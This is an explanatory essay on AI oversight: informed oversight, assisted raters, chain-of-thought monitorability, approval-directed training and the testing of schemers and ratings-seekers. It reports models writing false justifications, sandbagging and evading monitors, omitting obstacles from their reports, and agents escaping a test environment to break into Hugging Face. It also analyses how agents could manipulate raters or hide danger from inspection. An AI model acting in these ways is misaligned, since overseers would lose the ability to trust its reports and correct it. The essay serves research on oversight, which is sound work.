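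### Errors in common

A judge can't catch an error that it would make itself. Suppose a judge and an agent are each wrong on a share p of questions. The share on which both are wrong is

p² + φ p(1 − p)

Here φ measures how strongly a pair's errors are correlated. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.41 for people paired with an AI model and 0.60 for Sonnet paired with Gemini.

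With p at 0.35, about the error rate in the study, a person and a model would both be wrong on 22% of questions, and two models on 26%. Choosing perfectly between the two answers could therefore give 78% accuracy for a person and a model and 74% for two models, close to what the researchers measured. If the judge made exactly the same mistakes as the agent, φ would be 1 and accuracy could not exceed 65%, the same as with no judge.

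Sonnet and Gemini come from rival companies, so two copies of one model would presumably share even more errors. Christiano wants the assistant to share most of its machinery with the agent, so it is also likely to overlook the same things the agent does.

Mixing models seems to help panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave false beliefs to some of the judges in panels of seven, then had each panel discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve the accuracy of the others.

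### A checklist for an assisted overseer

Before using a team's ratings to train an agent, developers could check four things:

1. Accuracy on known cases. They should measure the people, the AI and the team on the same questions, chosen to resemble the agent's real work. They should repeat the test as raters gain practice or whenever the assistant changes, since help that was useful in one round of fact-checking had become useless or harmful by a later one.
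2. False approvals, counted apart from false rejections. Without help, Shi's raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. With help this fell to 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the assistant, while accuracy on safe plans rose, so an average would have hidden the loss. A false rejection usually costs one good action, but a false approval teaches the agent to repeat a bad one.
3. Reliance on wrong advice. The useful figure is the team's accuracy on cases where the assistant is wrong, compared with the people's accuracy on the same cases without it. A good assistant may seldom be wrong in an ordinary sample, so developers may have to plant errors, as Saunders and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for a verdict before showing them any advice.
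4. Results on the hardest cases, including those where the AI is confident and wrong. In Jain's fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 errors in all. Only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The AI was confident about the other 125, so no human rater's verdict counted.

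## Actions whose faults the overseer cannot see

Suppose Hugh asks an AI system for an original short story, and it gives him a good one with a plot copied from an obscure novel. The system has information about which novel it used, but Hugh would have to search everything ever published to detect the copying, even if he were cleverer than the system. If he rates the story highly, training will make copying more likely.

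Christiano used a similar example of plagiarised art to introduce the problem of informed oversight. An overseer has informed oversight if he can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Even a very intelligent overseer may lack it, because the agent may have found a fact or an argument that he hasn't.

### Knowing what the agent knows

Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and describes it with a strong overseer, B, and a weaker agent, A. The agent produces an action y and receives the rating B(y). The action's real value to the overseer is U(y). Training on ratings works as intended if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict the overseer's mistakes. In symbols,

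E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every action y that A considers

Here E_A[...] is the average over everything A thinks possible, given what it knows. The ratings can still be wrong, but if A has no idea which ones are too high, its best way to earn a high rating is to choose an action it believes is good. When A knows that it copied the story, it expects B(y) to be higher than U(y), and the condition fails.

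Christiano's other example is an agent that defends a computer network. Hugh can watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence may do a lot of damage. When Wei Dai asked in a forum discussion why such an agent would cause trouble, Christiano replied that Hugh might reward it whenever he sees no sign of an attack. The agent would then search for actions that lead Hugh to conclude that nobody attacked him, and weakening his ability to detect attacks would work as well as stopping them.

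The agent gets its advantage from training on a huge amount of data, which teaches it patterns that nobody has written down. Hugh can study the same data but may not find those patterns.

Dai pointed out that an approval-directed agent's overseer is supposed to rate actions by foresight. Christiano answered that people often expect an action to work because similar ones have worked before. If last month's quiet weeks were due to a broken alarm, the overseer, Hugh, would mistakenly expect similar actions to work again.

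Informed oversight doesn't require Hugh to understand everything about how the agent works. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The method probably uses no knowledge that its user lacks, although finding the same line by hand would be much harder.

### How selection finds the overseer's mistakes

An agent that looks for the highest rating will tend to find whatever its overseer overrates. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of wrongly convincing Hugh. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one action does so is

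1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%. Halving Hugh's error rate would only bring this down to 92%. To get it down to 1%, he would have to be wrong about only 1 action in 100,000.

An overrated action does harm only if it gets the top rating, but overrated actions often will. A good plan usually has visible drawbacks, so Hugh might give the best one 0.8. He might give 0.95 to a worse plan because he can't see its drawbacks. The agent would then take the worse plan, even though Hugh rated nearly every other action correctly.

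The danger is smaller than calculated if the 1,000 actions are variations on a few ideas, because Hugh's errors about them will overlap. But training increases the danger, because each undeserved high rating makes the agent more likely to propose something similar next time.

This can happen even if the agent does not want to deceive anyone. In another forum discussion, one participant imagined an agent whose thoughts about an unrelated topic happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The flaw produces a high rating, which reinforces those thoughts. The overseer could not detect this by searching the agent's mind for hostile plans, because there would be none.

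A commenter on Christiano's republished essay imagined an extreme version of the search, run on an immensely powerful computer with an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. The computer describes every available action to a simulated Hugh, who turns a dial to show his approval. The computer then takes the action with the highest reading. The commenter expected this search to find a sequence of actions that would brainwash Hugh into approving.

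Christiano replied that the computer would find such a sequence only if Hugh rated whole sequences. If Hugh rated single actions, the computer would look for single actions that led him to approve. Christiano added that the harm would come from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out. He conceded that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges, even if the process proposing them is dumb. Ideally, he said, Hugh should be smarter than that process.

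Rating single actions leaves less room for a misleading description but doesn't remove the problem. The present Hugh doesn't want to be brainwashed, so he would usually reject a plan to brainwash him. That protection fails if the description of the action changes his judgment. His rating would then reflect how persuasive the description was, whether the action was good, useless or harmful.

Christiano's essay had suggested that an agent could also choose the steps of its own reasoning by whether Hugh would approve of them. Such an agent wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because he wouldn't approve of the search. A commenter objected that this only moves Hugh's errors from his ratings of actions to his ratings of the agent's thoughts. Christiano replied that the idea wasn't really relevant to AI built with methods like those already in use.

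### Three kinds of hidden fault

Hugh can overlook a fault for different reasons, and each calls for a different kind of help.

| Why Hugh misses the fault | Example | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| The description leaves out a harmful effect | A filter for newsletters also deletes invoices | The missing fact |
| The agent doesn't disclose its reason | The assistant sends Hugh a contract on Friday evening because he reads less carefully then | The agent's reason for choosing that time |
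| The action is too complex to judge | A 40,000-line update to the mail software contains a security flaw | A way to analyse the whole update |

The overseer lacks a fact about the copied story, and the network traffic is too complex for the overseer to evaluate. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agents' decisions depended on nationality, but their summaries never mentioned it.

A fuller description would reveal the deleted invoices, but it wouldn't help with the software update, because Hugh already has every line of code and can't tell what the lines do together. The contract is the hardest case, because Hugh could know exactly what the assistant will do and when, and still see nothing wrong.

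### Sharing the agent's data and computation

Dai suspected that the overseer was at a disadvantage mainly because the agent retains what it learned in training, while the overseer approaches each action afresh. He proposed giving the overseer access to the training data. Christiano said that such access is one reason to think informed oversight might be possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the overseer can use the data as effectively as the agent does.

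Giving the overseer more computing power also increases the total computation needed. If each rating takes ten times as much computation as the agent's decision, rating every action multiplies the total by 11, while rating 1 action in 100 adds only 10%. Amplification already relies on rating only a sample of actions, and Christiano said an overseer that uses ten times as much computation as the agent must rate fewer than a tenth of the agent's actions.

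Dai questioned whether training on so few ratings could match ordinary reinforcement learning. He also expected the agent to have less capacity for finding good actions. An agent with a simple reward can check many possible actions quickly, but one with a sophisticated overseer may have to use much of its capacity to predict that overseer.

More data and computation would help most with the newsletter filter, because Hugh's assistants could run it on old messages and notice the missing invoices. The extra data and computation would help with the software update only if the team knew how to analyse the update.

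### Requiring an explanation

Christiano also considered having the agent explain each action and rewarding it for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* identifies a problem that arises when a good explanation lowers the overseer's rating.

Some invented numbers show why this is hard to fix. Hugh would rate the newsletter filter 0.9 if he didn't know about the invoices and 0.2 if he did. With a bonus of 0.5 for a full explanation, disclosure earns the assistant 0.7 and silence earns 0.9, so it stays silent. If Hugh raises the bonus to 1, disclosure earns 1.2 and the assistant tells him. But suppose a harmless filter, also worth 0.9, is hard to explain and earns a bonus of only 0.2. Its total is 1.1, so the assistant prefers the harmful filter because that one is easier to explain.

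Explanations also tend to favour the action. Christiano told Dai that an overseer sometimes needs hints about why an action is bad. This leads towards debate, where a second AI has a reason to give those hints. He also thought an agent could learn something from complicated patterns in its training data that no hint would convey. The mixed results for assisted raters are another reason to doubt explanations, since persuasive ones drew people towards wrong answers as well as right ones.

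In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes making up for a small chance of detection with a large penalty. Hugh could check the copied story against a book picked at random from 10,000, one of which is the source. He would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the copy. If copying would raise the rating by 0.5, the penalty would have to be more than 5,000 to outweigh that gain on average.

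Saunders assumes that the overseer can specify a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the agent, and that the agent correctly understands the penalty. The second assumption is demanding, because an agent that copied 1,000 stories would have only about a 10% chance of ever being penalised and so could hardly learn about the penalty from experience.

### Looking inside the agent

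An overseer who could inspect the agent's reasoning directly wouldn't have to rely on its explanations. *Informed oversight* describes this remedy, which mainly requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent is built. A method that worked for many kinds of agent would be better.

Christiano thinks interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI systems, could help here in two ways. It could show the overseer what the agent knows about an action, and it could identify cases where the agent would behave differently, so that developers can train it on them. He doesn't assume that the solution will resemble current interpretability research.

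In the discussion about flaws that training can exploit by accident, one researcher proposed inspecting versions of the agent saved during training. If a fault appears, the developers return to the last good version and retrain from there. They could find that version among 1,000 in about ten inspections by halving the search range each time. The overseer wouldn't have to be certain of a fault, because developers could also retrain an agent he couldn't understand until it became clearer. The researcher assumed that training changes agents gradually, and said that what the overseer should look for was still a very open question.

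Developers have begun to use simple forms of inspection. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI monitors its frontier training runs with activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use. When OpenAI replayed the records of an incident in which its agents broke into the company Hugging Face, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI already knew what had happened, and a system that can detect an escape is still far from showing an overseer everything an agent knows about an action.

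### Refusing what nobody understands

Dai asked why the overseer couldn't simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale he didn't understand. This would limit the agent to its overseer's level for a while, but amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. Suppose the email assistant has learned that one supplier offers better terms when Hugh writes on a Thursday. If Hugh refuses to act on this until somebody explains it, he loses the better terms. By the time an amplified team can explain it, the agent may have found subtler patterns that the team can't explain. Christiano thought refusal could therefore leave the agent permanently behind competitors that act on whatever works.

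Dai thought Hugh could approve of writing on Thursdays after seeing that it worked. Christiano answered that this would bring back the original danger, since the agent may know why an action that looks good isn't good. For example, a trainee might answer the supplier's email on Thursdays and agree to terms that the supplier later disputes.

He also doubted that anyone could draw the line that refusal depends on. Almost every action has some consequences that people understand and others they don't, and nobody can rule out a consequence they haven't thought of.

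Dai then suggested that Hugh ask how much he would approve of an action if it had been his own idea. Hugh would sometimes approve of something with bad consequences, but he would make the same mistakes if he were in charge. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why they work. The exceptions are lucky guesses and powerful searches, which he considers dangerous for the same reason. Dai wasn't fully persuaded, because a person with a faulty attack detector might also try many defences and keep the one that happened to fool it.

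Late in the exchange, Dai was still asking for an example of why refusal would be uncompetitive. How uncompetitive it is probably depends on the work. Hugh's assistant could refuse every unexplained trick and still handle his email well, while an agent that designs drugs or materials might need to rely on patterns nobody can explain. Refusal is easiest to defend when a hidden fault could do great harm and the work can wait.

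Another commenter proposed a more selective form of refusal. Developers would train many models of Hugh's judgment on different parts of his ratings, and reject an action if any model predicted that he would disapprove. This protects against a few mistaken ratings, but it also rejects more good actions. It doesn't help with a fault that none of Hugh's ratings reflect, because none of the models would detect it.

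### How far to trust written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It takes little effort to read and can reveal a reason that the final answer omits, so it looks like a partial solution to informed oversight.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always include what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written reasoning even when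 the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint passed other tests of faithfulness, so the low percentages may make written reasoning look less informative than it is.

Early in 2026, OpenAI had reason for optimism because its models could hardly control the text of their reasoning. Researchers gave models rules to follow while reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" when answering a genetics question. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the models tested stayed below 10%.

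That changed within months. According to OpenAI figures reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9% when their reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). The result for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder for models to control. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

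In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is less "monitorable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses the term to mean how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour appears in its written reasoning (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). It measured this with and without pushing the model to evade its monitors. When pushed, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

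OpenAI says this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its wider evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, which suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

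Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work, which is a direct failure of informed oversight. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects written reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

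Reading an agent's reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitors missed when they saw only the actions.

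Hugh can still use the agent's reasoning to lower a rating when the agent admits a fault, but he has little reason to raise a rating because an explanation is reassuring. He could have one monitor read only the actions and another read everything, then investigate whenever either raises an alarm. In the British simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of violations, though probably with more false alarms. He should also be careful about basing training ratings on the reasoning, because that rewards the agent for writing what he likes to read.

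Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that safety experts worried less about the design's effect on Astra than about other companies taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable, since other developers might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

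## Testing whether the trained agent keeps to approved actions

Ratings reward what an agent does, and an agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to rewarded actions. If an AI earns a high reward for picking up litter, training strengthens the parts of its network that make it do so. Training strengthens motivations in the same way. Redwood defines these as patterns that favour whatever the AI believes will lead to a particular result. When two motivations lead to the same actions, they earn the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for strengthening one over the other.

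### Three assistants with the same record

Suppose Hugh trains three email assistants, and each ends up with an average rating of 0.95.

- The approval-directed assistant does what it expects Hugh to approve of now.
- The ratings-seeker wants high ratings, including the ones it will get later.
- The schemer wants something else, such as a copy of itself running where Hugh can't switch it off. It works well because Hugh would retrain or replace it otherwise.

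Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also identifies three main families of motivation that would do as well as possible in training, though it doesn't claim the list is complete. Training with MONA wouldn't necessarily separate Hugh's assistants. It gives the ratings-seeker no extra reward for planning ahead, but it doesn't penalise it as long as its actions match the others'.

To tell the assistants apart, Hugh needs situations in which their aims call for different actions.

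| Situation | Approval-directed assistant | Ratings-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious complaint arrives the day before Hugh's yearly review of the assistant | Shows it to him | Hides it if he is unlikely to find out | Probably shows it to him, to keep his trust |
| Hugh asks for work that nobody will ever rate | Does it as he would wish | May do it carelessly | May do it carelessly, or use the time for its own aim |
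| The assistant finds a way to run a copy of itself outside Hugh's control | Tells him about it | Uses it only if that would raise its ratings | Uses it if it expects to succeed |

These predictions assume the assistant believes the situation is real. If the ratings-seeker suspects somebody will secretly rate the work, it will do the work properly. If the schemer suspects a trap, it will tell Hugh about the way out. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. Even a bad result doesn't prove a bad motive, because an approval-directed assistant might have misjudged what Hugh wanted.

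In his 2020 essay against myopic training, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested that if an agent's plan changes greatly when its supervisor starts paying more attention, the original plan was probably manipulative. Testers could give an assistant the same task twice, with signs of close supervision only the second time, and compare its plans.

The unrated work is harder to test. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that AIs with motives like the ratings-seeker's will do well only in ways that people can easily verify, and compares the rest of their work to a Potemkin village. Testers can't easily verify that work either, so they need tasks that look impossible to check but whose answers they secretly know.

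### Approval for each step of reasoning

Christiano's 2014 essay distinguishes an agent that maximises approval from one that is approval-directed internally. The first kind chooses the action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate highest, and may use any reasoning that helps it find that action. An internally approval-directed agent also chooses each step of its reasoning by whether Hugh would approve of that step. If this second kind of agent were drafting a reply to a supplier for Hugh, it might look up the supplier's earlier messages, because Hugh would want it to. It wouldn't search for wording that Hugh tends to misread, even if that would earn a higher rating.

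Christiano's *In defense of maximization* explains why this matters. It describes an agent that always chooses the action its overseer would rate highest in a review, although only a few of its actions are reviewed in advance. Christiano admits that approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and that the two are most likely to diverge at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or even one that takes over his computer as soon as he views it. Christiano thinks it would be unfortunate to build a system that actively looks for such failures, but concedes that an approval-maximiser is such a system.

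Christiano gave four reasons for being less worried. An overseer who rates actions leaves fewer openings for such failures than one who rates outcomes. Equally capable AI systems can help the overseer by arguing against a proposal. Slightly weaker ones can look for flaws in the rating process beforehand, which matters most for attacks that nobody could undo. And the agent can be approval-directed internally, so that it doesn't look for flaws to exploit. Christiano had no credible concrete scenario in which maximisation seemed especially dangerous. He thought the biggest question was how far approval could plausibly organise an AI's internal behaviour.

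Working out whether Hugh, the overseer, would approve of a thought takes further thoughts, which raise the same question. Christiano answers that the process has to end in simple routines, which run because they are the next instructions in the program. The same is true of a goal-directed agent, which doesn't consider its goal each time it moves a number in memory. If these routines are weaker than the overseer, he expects any search they make for flaws to be a smaller and more familiar problem.

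He thought approval might already be a practical way to build small parts of a program. He had recently written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a simple rule that worked only moderately well. Instead, he could have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, with uncertain cases referred back to him. A drawback is that much more data is available about cause and effect than about what a particular user approves of.

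The argument also makes the strong assumption that Hugh's judgments are coherent, so that steps he rates highly add up to behaviour he would approve of. For example, Hugh might approve of the agent learning when he is busiest, and of it sending contracts at convenient times, without noticing that the two together let a bad contract through.

### Maximisation under another name

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice sorts objections to the idea into two kinds. One is that an approval-directed agent is still trying to maximise something, so it should have the usual reasons to trick its overseer. A critic Rice quotes grants that the agent might avoid maximising because its overseer disapproves of it. But the critic sees no assurance that the agent's alternative won't amount to maximising unless somebody specifies the mathematics behind it.

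Christiano himself raises the other objection, that goal-directed processes inside the agent might eventually overpower the part that defers to Hugh. Choosing every internal step by approval is supposed to prevent this, so both objections depend on whether anyone can build an agent that works this way.

Rice notes that Christiano's reply about rating single actions depends on what counts as an action, since Christiano sometimes uses the word for something as broad as helping the user stay in control.

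A participant in a forum discussion argued that errors in a trained predictor of approval should make an approval-directed agent less useful but not hostile, because the agent follows the predictor's recommendations and has not itself been selected for earning approval. This is a reasonable defence of the agent Christiano first described, which has a predictor and a fixed rule for using it. The argument is weaker for agents trained with MONA or decoupled approval, because those methods adjust the agent's own policy towards higher ratings.

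Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objects to any design in which one part of an AI proposes plans and the AI aims to get a high grade for them. He thinks this objection rules out approval-directed agents that choose from a rich set of actions. His argument is strongest against the ratings-seeker, whose goal is the grade itself. Training on grades may or may not produce that goal.

In 2014, Christiano thought that some ways of building AI probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. His example was a black-box search, which tests possible agents by their behaviour without examining how they work. Such a search might eventually find an agent as intelligent as a person, and could select for some kind of goal-directed behaviour, but he expected selecting for approval-direction to be difficult. He later dropped this conclusion and prioritised either making black-box training produce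 approval-directed agents or finding out exactly what prevented it.

The new view makes the proposal relevant to modern AI, but it also makes internal approval-direction harder to check. A programmer who writes the rule for choosing each step of thought knows that rule, but someone who trains a neural network sees its actions and the reasoning it writes down. That written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer.

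### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

Ngo distinguishes myopic training, which MONA uses, from myopic thinking, in which the agent doesn't choose actions for their long-term results. Ngo argues that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking, and that the training alone isn't enough for the safety case.

His first argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's rating of action a in situation s. Ngo shows that an ordinary agent, one that does count later rewards, would value every action at exactly M(s, a) if its reward were

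R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is any action available there, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Hugh rates a reply 0.8, the best action afterwards would get 0.9, and γ is 0.9. The reward for the reply is then 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01. An ordinary agent adds the discounted value of what comes next, 0.81, which brings the total back to Hugh's rating of 0.8. So in theory, the same ways of thinking do well under both kinds of training. If long-term planning helps an ordinary agent find reward, it can also help a myopically trained agent work out which actions its overseer will rate highly.

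This equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its training, as Ngo acknowledges. It also depends on constructing a reward to match the overseer's ratings, which isn't how designers usually choose rewards. Rohin Shah agreed in the comments that an ordinary agent trained on this reward would have no more incentive to cause a catastrophe than one trained on the ratings. He asked why anyone would convert the ratings into a reward, since they already show which actions deserve credit. The equivalence is a good reason to think any safety comes from the ratings more than from the short horizon, but it doesn't show that typical rewards are as safe as typical ratings.

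Shah's main argument for approval was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. He gave the example of an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this earned reward, though a person rating its steering wouldn't have approved. Ngo replied that if a supervisor approves of whatever he expects to yield more berries, a berry-collecting agent will learn the same harmful methods as one rewarded for berries directly. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove if he saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries.

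Ngo and Shah eventually agreed on where they differed. Ngo thought that a supervisor could train a highly capable agent only by estimating the consequences of its actions, which brings back the problems of reward. Shah thought that an overseer more intelligent than the agent could judge its actions in other ways too. But he agreed with Ngo that myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic thinking, and he had never considered such thinking the main benefit of the training.

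Ngo also argued that myopic training doesn't prevent manipulation. In his example, an AI is learning to write bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, and plans one that contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the supervisor predicts it in detail, he imagines the propaganda, is swayed by it and rates the opening slightly higher. Training then strengthens the AI's plan to manipulate him. Ngo thinks a supervisor who can't predict the book that well also can't reward good plans that depend on details, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

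The part of this dilemma about the rocket is weaker, because an engineer can approve of careful work on bolts without foreseeing the finished rocket, and a supervisor can approve of a promising opening without imagining every later page. Turner made the related point that many separate judgments would have to fit together to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the judgments aren't really separate when they all rest on the same prediction of where the plan leads.

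Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes an incentive to pursue hacks but doesn't guarantee that the model has no other motive to pursue them. If developers give a model a "character", for example, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged. An assistant that already wanted long-lasting influence could keep that aim through MONA training, as long as the aim never lowered its ratings.

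The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes the motives behind scheming more likely to arise, which is still a reason to favour short training steps. But he also counts short tasks as this kind of training if they aim to teach long-term optimisation. MONA's steps could be such tasks, since the overseer rates each action for how useful it will be later. It is therefore unclear how much MONA lowers the risk of scheming, and none of its experiments measured motives.

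### Penalising the chance of a catastrophe

Developers can also look for bad motives during training and penalise them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes combining approval with relaxed adversarial training. The agent learns from the ratings of a person who consults copies of it, as in Christiano's amplification. With the same help, that person inspects the agent for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour and estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Training then raises the agent's ratings and lowers that estimate.

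Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual situation in which the agent misbehaves. A scheming agent might misbehave only when it has a real chance to escape, which testers can't safely create. Relaxed adversarial training can penalise an agent because its internal workings make a catastrophe look likely, even if nobody has seen it misbehave.

The two signals can be combined in one score:

score = approval − λ × estimated probability of catastrophe

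The weight λ determines how much the estimated chance of catastrophe lowers an agent's score. Hubinger doesn't give it a value, so this example uses 10. If an agent has an approval of 0.9 and an estimated 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its score is 0.9 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.4. An agent with an approval of 0.8 and an estimated chance of 0.1% scores 0.79, so training favours the second agent.

Deception may be hard to detect directly, so Hubinger suggests checking for something simpler that would rule it out. One candidate is myopic thinking, in which an agent chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as the rating of this one action, and ignores the output's later effects. Hubinger says that verifying this could be a way to produce approval-directed agents. This check would exclude both the ratings-seeker, which cares about later ratings, and the schemer.

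The overseer would need transparency tools that show how the agent chooses its actions, especially whether their expected consequences influence the choice. The tools would also have to work on an agent that is trying to distort their results. Hubinger thinks inspecting a finished agent is unlikely to catch deception, because the agent may already be hiding it by then. A penalty applied throughout training could steer the agent away from deception before it starts.

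But the penalty also rewards agents whose danger is harder for the overseer to detect. Suppose training finds a version of the more impressive agent whose internal workings are harder to read, so that the overseer's estimate of the danger falls from 5% to 0.1%. The agent is as dangerous as before, but its score rises from 0.4 to 0.89, the highest of the three. Hubinger acknowledges that training could produce agents that pass the inspection without meeting the condition it is supposed to check.

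Hubinger thinks training on approval may make this worse than training on imitation would, because it directly rewards the agent for fooling its rater. The agent might hide facts from the inspector or become harder to interpret. But an agent trained to give helpful answers may also make the assisted overseer a better inspector, and Hubinger leaves open which effect would be larger. He also finds it hard to guarantee that agents trained this way would be safe even if they pursued approval exactly as intended, since each overseer relies on models that also pursue approval.

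As a precaution, developers could keep some inspection tools out of training and use them only for a final check. If an agent passes the inspection used in training but fails the final check, developers have reason to suspect that it learned to satisfy the inspector. They can compare the results only a few times, though, because choosing new agents by the final check gradually turns it into another training signal.

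### What a clean test record allows

Suppose testers put Hugh's assistant through 3,000 independent trials and never see it take an action that he would reject. If the assistant takes such an action with probability p in each trial, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate for which this chance is at least 5%. The highest such rate is

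p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. Over a million actions, an assistant with that rate would take about 1,000 that Hugh would reject. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million clean trials. If they saw a single failure in the original 3,000, the limit would rise to about 0.16%.

The calculation is less reassuring if the trials aren't independent. If the testers wrote 60 situations and worded each in 50 ways, the assistant might respond identically to every wording of a situation. The testers would then learn no more from the 3,000 trials than from 60, and the limit would be about 4.9%.

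It also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Suppose a schemer misbehaves at one real opportunity in ten but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in them. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%, which a clean record can't exclude. The record therefore doesn't rule out a real rate of 10%. If the schemer recognised every test, no number of clean trials would rule out misbehaviour in real work.

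*Giving AIs safe motivations* calls situations in which an AI could succeed at rogue behaviour "dangerous inputs". Testers can't use these freely, because a failed test would be the accident they want to prevent. They have to predict how an agent would behave with real power from how it behaves without it. An agent that can tell the difference may behave well in every test because it recognises that it lacks real power.

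Motives can also change after testing. Redwood Research warns that a copy of a model that starts pursuing an ambitious goal during its work might pass that goal on to other copies. Developers would therefore have to keep testing agents while they are in use, especially those that share notes or write instructions for one another.

### Testing whether approval helps

Testers need far fewer trials to find frequent misbehaviour than rare misbehaviour. If an agent exceeds its authority in 30% of runs, nine independent runs have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If it does so in 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance. A developer who ran only ten trials would miss the problem about 3% of the time at the 30% rate and 60% of the time at the 5% rate.

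Finding that an agent took unapproved actions doesn't explain why it took them. In the incident Business Today described, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and then broke into Hugging Face. A ratings-seeker might do this if it expected a higher score, and a schemer might do it to pursue its own aim. But an agent only trying to complete its assignment might also do it if it misjudged what it was allowed to do.

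OpenAI isn't known to have trained those agents to be approval-directed, so although the incident shows the problem, it doesn't test whether approval-directed training would fix it. To test that directly, testers could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one in the ordinary way and one on step-by-step approval, then give both the same opportunities to exceed their authority. If the ordinary copy did so in 6% of runs and approval training halved that rate, testers would need about 750 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
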